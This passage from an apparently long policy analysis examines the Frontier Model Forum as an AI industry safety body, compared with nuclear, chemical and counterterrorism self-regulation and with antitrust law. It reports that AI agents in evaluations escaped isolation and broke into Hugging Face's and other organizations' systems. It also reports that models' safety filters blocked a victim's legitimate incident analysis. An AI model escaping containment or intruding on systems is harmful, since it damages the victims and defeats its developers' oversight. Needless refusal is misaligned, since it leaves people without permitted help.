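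The FMF's own draft followed by 10 November, when *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) described a scale based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. Anthropic may well have supplied the starting point, in which case the FMF was mainly the forum where a member's draft became a joint proposal. But both drafts could also have drawn on CVSS, a similar system that software security teams have long used to rate ordinary flaws.

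A shared severity scale could also help people outside the membership. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes how developers respond to FAR.AI, the non-profit he leads, which tests models for many of them before release. They listen, but they dispute how severe a flaw is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would reduce disagreement about severity, but it wouldn't give FAR.AI access to the FMF's channel.

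### The Hugging Face attack

A more serious test came in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, and OpenAI admitted the following week that the agents were its own, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI's technical report dates its discovery to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI therefore seems to have told the public soon after it found out, but Hugging Face had noticed the attack first.

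Each company left gaps in its first account. Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, and was still checking whether customer data was affected. The Record reported that OpenAI didn't say what data its agents had reached or how long they had been inside. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July, AI executives were publicly demanding more details and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Executives outside the FMF's member companies would have had no access to its channel, so their demands don't prove that the channel had failed.

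More information came out in August, as the table shows. Forlini (2026) covered the talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) is the source for METR's findings.

| Date | Who disclosed it | To whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public | An AI system had broken into its infrastructure |
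| By 22 July | OpenAI | The public | Its own agents were responsible |
| 5 August | Two OpenAI employees | The Black Hat conference | The origins of the breach went back to a test on 7 May |
| 26 August | OpenAI | The public | Its promised technical report |
| 26 August | METR | The public | About 700 agents had attacked over six days, instead of one or two |

The FMF had no visible part in this. OpenAI turned to outside advisers, its own safety committee and independent research groups. The FMF may have passed warnings to the other five members in private, since the agreement covers models that act autonomously, but neither the FMF nor OpenAI has announced any. Hugging Face wasn't a member, so the agreement gave it no right to a warning.

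The FMF published its May brief, which included advice on near misses, five days after the test that OpenAI later traced the breach to. If OpenAI noticed anything odd in May, it could have warned the other members then. But companies can report only what they notice, and OpenAI apparently didn't realize its own agents were involved in the attack until after Hugging Face disclosed it.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The two companies' failures were similar enough that a warning from Anthropic in the spring might have led OpenAI to check how well its own tests were isolated, but Anthropic may not have known about the problem by then.

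Hugging Face also needed help that no information-sharing agreement provides. Its security team tried to use frontier AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, so the team used an open-weight model on its own machines. The FMF's members could agree in advance to give verified victims of an attack emergency access to models with fewer restrictions. The FMF's May brief describes incident response as work for the affected developer's own teams, with help from outside specialists and sometimes government agencies, but doesn't discuss help from rival developers.

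### Assessors inside OpenAI

The attack led OpenAI to promise outsiders more access to its work. In September, Sam Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organizations would become "embedded assessors", with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. The assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information.

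Many researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule might discourage employees from raising complaints about management.

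OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements on things they learn informally. But Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he had reason to be angry, but he also knew better than most people what investigators need to see.

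Because the assessors don't sell competing models, they will probably learn things that OpenAI would never send to Google or Meta. But the other FMF members will see only what OpenAI agrees to publish or chooses to share. If the assessors find a danger that also exists at other companies, OpenAI will still have to decide whether to warn its competitors, and the payoff table applies to that decision too.

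### The AI Safety Fund

Apollo Research also has a grant from the AI Safety Fund to build monitors that detect when AI agents are scheming. OpenAI is one of the fund's original donors, so it has helped pay for research by a group that now assesses its models. Because the donors pool their money, this is less of a conflict of interest than a direct payment would be.

The fund is the clearest example of the FMF serving as a resource, since people outside the membership apply for its money and use it for their own research. The FMF has described the fund both as worth over $10 million and as a $12 million initiative. Its two rounds of grants total about $9.2 million, so it probably had less than $3 million left at the end of 2025, even before administrative costs.

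The fund's first round of grants supported work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. For the second, it invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It received more than 100 and funded the 11 listed in the FMF's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. FAR.AI is studying how far safety measures lag behind attackers, and the University of Illinois is testing the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. Either project's results could embarrass the companies that donated the money. Other grants produce tools for the companies' own safety teams. Nemesys Insights, another second-round grantee, had already used the fund's money to write about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial weapons and was waiting for a security review before releasing them.

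The FMF has taken over choosing the grantees from the Meridian Institute, which announced the fund in October 2023 as a partner of the FMF. An older version of the FMF's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime". The call for second-round proposals closed in January 2025, months before the handover. The FMF described the review as rigorous but didn't name the reviewers, so it isn't clear how much of the selection Meridian had finished before the FMF took over.

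Direct management gives the FMF's staff more to decide, and perhaps more independence from the members than they have when drafting a brief. It also removes an outside organization between the companies and the researchers. The FMF plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", and must now decide which problems qualify. A researcher who wanted to check one company's claims about its safeguards could previously apply to Meridian, but would now have to apply to an organization with that company on its board.

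## What have self-governing bodies in other industries achieved?

The FMF is barely three years old and keeps much of its work confidential, so there is little evidence yet of what it can achieve. Companies in other industries have run joint safety bodies for longer. American nuclear utilities founded one that inspects their plants. Chemical manufacturers wrote a safety code and let each company judge its own progress, and economists later measured whether the companies that adopted it polluted less. Internet companies built a shared system for finding terrorist material, and some of them also belong to the FMF.

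### Nuclear utilities that inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities with no connection to the plant had to defend their own reactors, and later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes what followed as a surprising success for self-regulation. The utilities were hostages of each other because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all the others.

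INPO sends teams to its members' plants, sometimes with executives from other utilities as advisers. Each team presents its findings to the owner's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant on a scale where 5 is the lowest rating. The results are confidential. A chief executive who gets a bad rating can't easily dismiss it as the work of outsiders who don't understand reactors.

INPO's dispute with the Philadelphia Electric Company over its Peach Bottom plant shows the strength and limits of this pressure. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history of the dispute in a letter to a committee of the company's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter on the company's behalf to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator.

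INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984, more than two years before the plant closed. INPO then met the company's top two executives to raise its concerns and gave the chief executive a written warning, dated 2 January 1985, that managers were unwilling to correct staff or enforce standards. A year later it put the plant in the lowest category. Management was so defensive about the rating that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter. INPO sent a team back in April 1986, and Pate met both executives privately that month. By November the rating had risen to 4.

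On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC learned of this from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the control room more professional. The engineers had told the utility's managers first, but nothing changed.

INPO didn't learn until December 1987 how badly operators had behaved in the control room. The company at first refused to show it the records of an internal investigation, but relented after Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts. Witnesses had described video games, paper-ball fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO's inspectors had criticized the supervision of operators for years, but Pate's chronology mentions no report of sleeping before the shutdown, presumably because operators stayed awake when they knew inspectors were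 watching.

After the shutdown, the executives treated the trouble as a problem at one plant. Pate bypassed them and told a committee of the board in August 1987 that its causes lay in the company's head office. He warned that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but that its improvements probably wouldn't last. INPO inspected the plant again in September and returned it to the lowest category. In his January letter, Pate complained that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable.

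He also asked the company to send the letter to the NRC, the plant's co-owners and the plant's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Since 1984, the insurer had required access to INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked trouble with its insurer as well as embarrassment.

Austin told the NRC that Pate's letter raised "no new substantive issues". But he wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility and that the company was looking for an outsider to lead its nuclear division.

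INPO was clearly an actor here, in the sense used for the FMF. It held a view that a member's executives rejected and took it to people with power over them. The members had made this possible by letting INPO into their plants and allowing its findings to reach boards and insurers. But INPO's private pressure hadn't fixed Peach Bottom by the time the regulator closed it. INPO also wasn't alone in its diagnosis, since the NRC had criticized management's defensiveness in June 1986.

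King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice chose to reveal its own assessment to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, the shutdown came first, more than nine months before Pate's letter.

It is also hard to know how much safer INPO made the industry overall. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews. They are good evidence of how executives experienced the pressure, but they can't show how much safety would have improved without INPO, because the NRC was putting pressure on the same plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a program at about the same time. This leaves researchers few non-members to compare members with, and the FMF's six members pose a similar problem.

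INPO has another weakness as a model for AI. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited economic competition between nuclear utilities. A utility that admitted a safety problem to INPO was unlikely to lose its customers to a neighboring one, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers.

### A chemical safety code without inspectors

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. According to King and Lenox, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition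 of membership.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. The codes specified what companies had to organize but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide how much and where, and King and Lenox suggest that using less office paper could have counted. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel members that fell short, but by the time of the study it had never done so.

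One plausible prediction was that companies in such a program would learn from one another, come to share higher standards, and feel ashamed of lagging behind. Another was that the program would work as what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen", letting a dirty company look as responsible as a clean one. Poor performers would then be keen to join and would have less reason to improve once they had.

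King and Lenox could test this because American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. At any given time after Responsible Care began, between 130 and 160 of these companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and product type, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level.

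Suppose similar plants normally emit 100 units and one plant emits 130, which is 30 above the norm. The next year, the norm falls to 90 and the plant's emissions fall to 115, which is 25 above the norm. The plant has cut its emissions by 15 units, but its relative improvement is only 5 because this measure excludes the 10 units by which the norm fell. King and Lenox standardized these gaps so that they could compare different types of plant, and averaged them for each company.

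Companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care if they polluted heavily for their type of business or operated in a dirtier part of the chemical industry. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old rate.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

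Later researchers tried to account for companies choosing whether to join. If companies that expected trouble cutting pollution joined to get help, members would look bad even if the program worked. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used regulatory pressure on a company's other plants. When regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, but the pressure shouldn't directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute more or less when pressure elsewhere makes membership more likely, the program is a plausible cause.

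On this basis, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The exact figure should be treated with caution, because an earlier version of the paper reported an increase of 7 to 9 percent, and only under some assumptions. The estimate would also be misleading if Dow had moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana. But neither version showed that the program reduced pollution at the average plant.

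Responsible Care did much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that the program prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would have saved about $180 million a year.

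A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can stop production and bring bad publicity. It gains much less from reducing routine chemical releases that mostly affect its neighbours. Responsible Care may therefore have worked where members needed only good advice, and failed where they would have had to spend money for someone else's benefit. AI developers might similarly welcome one another's advice on preventing model theft, but do little about a danger that falls mainly on the public.

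The program also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory program. The companies wanted this protection, but it may have given them less reason to police one another, because a competitor's accidents now hurt them less.

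### Did outside auditors help?

By 2002 the association was changing Responsible Care. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the association responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. The association also pointed out that a UN summit in Johannesburg had recognized Responsible Care as a leading initiative. That recognition doesn't rebut a finding about emissions, but outside verification did address a real weakness.

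From 2005, the association required members to get outside certification of their management systems. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants and other plants before and after the change, and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

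| Study | Plants | Years | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 | 1987–1996 | Membership and pollution | Members improved no faster, and possibly more slowly |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 | 1988–2001 | Membership and pollution | 15.9 percent more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 | 1988–2001 | Membership and accidents | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |
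| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 | 1996–2010 | Certification and pollution | No discernible effect |
| Li and colleagues | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | Certification and accidents | No statistically significant effect |

The auditors may have made little difference because of what they checked. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain in an earlier draft that a company had to show it had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but certification didn't require a particular level of emissions. They also report that by 2002 the law covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so the old codes added little to what companies already had to do.

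The FMF's membership criteria have the same weakness, because they test only whether a process exists. At Peach Bottom, INPO's inspectors also watched how people worked, but they still missed a good deal.

### The forum against terrorist content

The closest parallel to the FMF is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). GIFCT's *Who We Are* dates its founding to 26 June 2017, when Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter (now X) announced it. The companies built it partly on a shared database of "hashes", or digital fingerprints of images and videos. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to the database, and the others can check uploads against it. They don't have to send one another the video, and each can decide whether to remove a match.

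A company risks very little by sharing a video's fingerprint, because the video doesn't reveal a flaw in its own product. The database, like the FMF's reports on outside attackers, is therefore poor evidence that rivals would report their own failures.

If one company mistakes a news report or evidence of a war crime for propaganda and adds it to the shared database, the others may remove it too, and the person who posted it may never learn which company made the first decision. GIFCT tries to address this partly by asking its outside advisory committee to help keep its work in line with international human rights law and to promote transparency.

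GIFCT began as a project run jointly by its four founding companies. In 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, and governments and technology companies responded with commitments called the Christchurch Call. The four companies then agreed to make GIFCT an independent organization with its own director and staff, according to HSToday's *Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, YouTube Overhaul Counterterrorism Efforts for Christchurch Call*. Nicholas Rasmussen, a former US counterterrorism official, became its first executive director. But its governing body in 2020 still consisted of senior representatives of the four founders, according to GIFCT's *Our Leadership*.

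The companies have kept control since then. GIFCT's *Governance* page lists Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as the founders with board seats. Other members elect up to two more companies each year, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. Google owns YouTube and Amazon owns Twitch, so four of the five companies on the board belong to the FMF or have a parent that does.

That page no longer lists X as a founder, although GIFCT still did in 2024. It doesn't include a reason, so X may have left or lost its seat. GIFCT has continued to operate without one of its four founders. GIFCT's *News & Updates* records that it activated its incident procedure in June and July 2026 after violent extremist events in Montreal and in Schongau, Germany. GIFCT announced both activations publicly, whereas the FMF has not named any incident in which its own channel helped.

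GIFCT differs from the FMF mainly in having an advisory committee. The FMF promised outside advisers in 2023 but seems never to have appointed any. Under GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026), the committee assesses GIFCT's progress and recommends priorities, and the board must respond formally. The committee elects its own chair, who can't represent a member company or a government and attends board meetings without a vote. Committee members shouldn't normally seek grants from GIFCT. Meta, Microsoft and Google's YouTube have thus accepted roughly the same kind of advisory arrangement at GIFCT that the FMF's founders promised.

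However, the committee cannot make the board follow its advice. GIFCT pays the chair and employs the committee's support staff, although the chair helps manage them. At the time of the Christchurch Call, HSToday reported that an independent committee would "oversee" GIFCT's governance, which suggests much more power than the right to a formal reply.

The committee may also have too few independent members. Its terms require at least 60 percent of its members to come from outside government, but GIFCT's governance page lists three people from civil society, six governments and two intergovernmental bodies. The list may be incomplete, since it doesn't name the chair or vice-chair. It also omits the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, which HSToday named as future members. The page links to the committee's annual reports for 2023 and 2024 but to only one response from the board.

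GIFCT is mostly a forum for exchanging information and a resource for the platforms that use its database. This doesn't show that it has reduced the amount of terrorist material online. Nobody outside the tech companies has data on that amount comparable to the chemical plants' emissions reports. The FMF's effect on safety is just as hard to measure.

### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King names three features of effective programs: pressure from government or campaigners, impartial checks on members, and a place to negotiate new rules. The FMF clearly provides the third. The three cases suggest a slightly longer list of conditions.

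| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 | GIFCT | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong after Bhopal | Some | Partly met |
| Inspection | Teams visited plants | Companies assessed themselves | None in its governance rules | Not met by any joint body |
| Sanctions | Reports to boards, co-owners, insurer and regulator | Expulsion, never used | None in its governance rules | Not met |
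| A regulator behind the body | The NRC | None enforced the codes | Governments advise | Partly met |
| Few members | Fewer than in chemicals | About 130 to 160 companies | Wide membership, small board | Met |

Only INPO met all five conditions, so we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered most. Companies in a more dangerous or more heavily regulated industry might have behaved better even without a joint body. Still, Responsible Care had a strong shared reputation to protect but failed to reduce pollution, so a shared reputation is probably not enough by itself.

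AI developers only partly share a reputation. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Many people now see AI companies that way. The Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's failure, but Anthropic disclosed similar failures within weeks, which made it harder to blame one careless company. However, when the government restricted Anthropic's Fable, customers could turn to a competitor. Companies are less likely to suffer for each other's failures if one can profit from another's disaster.

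The government has also shown that it can stop a model within days, but it has nothing like the NRC's standing knowledge of each plant. NRC officials could compare Pate's letter with their own reports on Peach Bottom, whereas in the Fable case officials had heard about the jailbreak from a competitor, according to unnamed sources cited by Fortune. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who have no stake in the result and know enough to judge it. The government is an outsider, but much of what it knows about AI models comes from the companies.

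With six members, the FMF is small enough for each company to notice if another does nothing, and for the companies to agree on joint inspections more easily than 160 chemical manufacturers could. The nearest equivalent to such inspections so far is OpenAI's group of embedded assessors, but OpenAI appoints them and removes confidential information before they publish. Their role would be closer to INPO's if they could report an unresolved danger to OpenAI's board or a regulator without first asking the company's executives.

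Sanctions are harder because, as King and Lenox point out, antitrust rules often limit how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. At Peach Bottom, INPO gave its findings to organizations that could shut the plant or cancel its insurance, rather than doing either itself. The FMF could be given a similar right to pass on its findings, but its members would first have to let it inspect their work.

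## Does competition law treat such a body as one actor or as many?

Before AI developers gave a joint body the power to inspect or punish them, their lawyers would have to consider whether a court might treat it as one actor or as many. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so it applies only when separate parties act together. A company can delay its own model for almost any reason, as long as it isn't monopolizing a market or threatening to. If six competitors agree on the same delay, customers lose the chance that one of them would have released its model sooner, and a court can ask the companies to justify the agreement.

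Courts therefore first ask whether a decision came from one business or from several acting together. If it came from several, they ask whether it restrains trade unreasonably. Some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal without further inquiry. Judges assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

### One business or thirty-two?

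The leading case on joint bodies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). Each of the league's 32 teams owns its own name and logo. In 1963 the teams formed a company to license them, and for decades it let several manufacturers make team caps. In December 2000 the teams voted to allow exclusive licences, and the company gave Reebok a ten-year exclusive licence for the caps. American Needle lost its licence and sued. The league replied that the teams and their licensing company were a single enterprise, which can't conspire with itself, and two lower courts agreed.

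The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It asked whether the arrangement joined "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests" and so deprived the market of independent decision-makers. The teams compete for players and fans, and they could have competed to license their logos. Forming a separate corporation didn't change that. In an earlier case, where mattress makers controlled the company that licensed the Sealy trademark to them and assigned them territories, the Court had looked at who was acting rather than at "the label of their hats". Sharing the profits was no defence either. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Provides Guidance on Applying Section 1 of the Sherman Act* quotes the justices' explanation that otherwise "any cartel could evade the antitrust law simply by creating a joint venture".

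By this standard the FMF is almost certainly several actors. Its directors work for six companies that sell competing models, and the FMF has no business of its own in which the companies' interests merge. Giving its executive director a vote wouldn't change much.

The legal test therefore differs from the ones political scientists use. In Gehring and Urbanski's view, members who pool a decision make their body more capable of acting in its own right, but a court may treat that pooling as the offence. Although INPO was an actor in Hurd's sense, utilities that agreed to obey it would still have been agreeing with one another.

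The Court sent the case back for assessment under the rule of reason, without ruling that the Reebok licence was illegal. It noted that football teams can justify many joint decisions because no team can produce a game alone. AI developers have a weaker version of this argument, since Google can build a model without OpenAI. They would have to show that a particular joint activity, such as comparing reports of attacks, achieves something none of them could achieve alone.

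### Who is responsible for what a standards body says?

A joint body can also be liable for what its members do in its name. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the society published a boiler safety code that most states had adopted. Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low, and it had won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee on the part of the code that covered such devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the code.

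The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman. He drafted the answer, and a full-time employee signed it on the society's letterhead. The answer implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying them.

In *Hydrolevel*, the Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, although the society hadn't approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Customers trusted the answer because it seemed to come from the society, which was also in the best position to stop members from misusing its name. The FMF would face a similar risk if its members' employees wrote a brief that made a competitor's safeguards look inadequate. It could still be liable if its own staff had only circulated the draft, so even a forum has a reason to check what its members write.

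In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), a company lost in court even though it had stayed within an association's rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and proposed adding it to the code. A panel of experts approved the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies then spent over $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

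The association's board decided that the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking them. A jury nevertheless awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which competitors may do together even for selfish reasons. The Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two, because Allied had used a vote inside a private association to keep out a competing product. Companies could still argue for a standard on its technical merits, but the association's procedures had to prevent members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

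Nobody can pack the FMF's board in this way, because each voting member appoints one director. But the members could get a similar result by refusing to admit a competitor that would have voted differently.

### Four things AI developers might do together

The table applies these cases to four activities. The entries are inferences, because the three cases concerned caps, boilers and conduit.

| Activity | Likely treatment | How settled is the law? |
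|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Lawful if the information is technical and the companies use it only for safety | Mostly settled for cyber threats, less so for the abilities of unreleased models |
| Agreeing on a common test | Usually lawful if its use is voluntary and the procedure is fair | Mostly settled |
| Refusing to release models below a standard | Depends on whether each company decides for itself and whether the standard shuts out competitors | Not settled |
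| Jointly slowing development | A court might condemn it as a limit on output | Not settled for AI safety, but earlier cases are unfavourable |

Sharing vulnerabilities carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covered technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans. A jailbreak fits this description well, but a warning that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen fits less well because it also reveals the sender's progress.

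In April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, declined to discuss reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating to stop others from copying their models. But he said his division monitors the AI industry, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Tests can also reveal commercial secrets, depending on their timing. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models, with each promising not to keep the other's data. Elon Musk's proposal that competitors test one another's models before release would be riskier, because every developer would learn what its competitors were about to launch.

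A common test becomes legally riskier once developers agree on what happens to models that fail it. A developer can decide by itself not to release a failing model, and a joint body can publish the scores and let customers choose. But if the developers promise one another not to release such models, they are jointly limiting what they sell. The risk would be greater still if they used the standard against outsiders. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court let a manufacturer sue over claims that a gas association had refused its burner a seal of approval and that the member utilities wouldn't supply gas for unapproved burners. The AI equivalent would be Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to other developers, refusing to host any model that a joint body hadn't approved.

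A joint slowdown would be the hardest to defend. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see it as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The court might not accept safety as an excuse. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

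The companies could reply that customers want safe products and that an agreed period of testing makes AI more useful to them. A benefit to customers counts under the rule of reason. But much of the benefit of a slowdown would go to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack, and it's doubtful that a court could weigh their benefit against customers' losses.

Joint work can also hold back safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American car makers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls while using a joint development program as cover. The companies settled without admitting to the conspiracy.

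### The dispute over a waiver

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei requested a narrow waiver that would cover "certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so.

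Amodei and OpenAI may disagree less than it seems. Lehane defended conversations about safety, which he compared to cooperation between airlines. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate how fast they improve their models. Existing law probably permits most of what Lehane described, but it is much less clear that it permits companies to decide on a pace together.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded on 15 September, stressing that he was giving his personal opinion. When companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, he said, "all of my alarm bells go off", because the two together could protect them from new competitors. If a joint body required a $20 million safety test, for example, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a small developer might have to leave the market. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American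 companies of forming a "cartel", The Straits Times reported. Gomez has an interest in the outcome because he competes with them, but an exemption could also harm companies like his.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Some lawmakers also worried that an exemption would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

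The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. He said any frontier developer could have a meeting but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. That seems to have changed by October, when Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would go well beyond Amodei's "narrow waiver".

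Opinion among antitrust specialists was closer to Woodward's. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published unsigned answers from experts it had consulted. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted official guidance. One recalled that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies shouldn't balance lost competition against safety at all. The Chamber didn't present this as a survey, but its contributors' reluctance to exempt an industry is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby.

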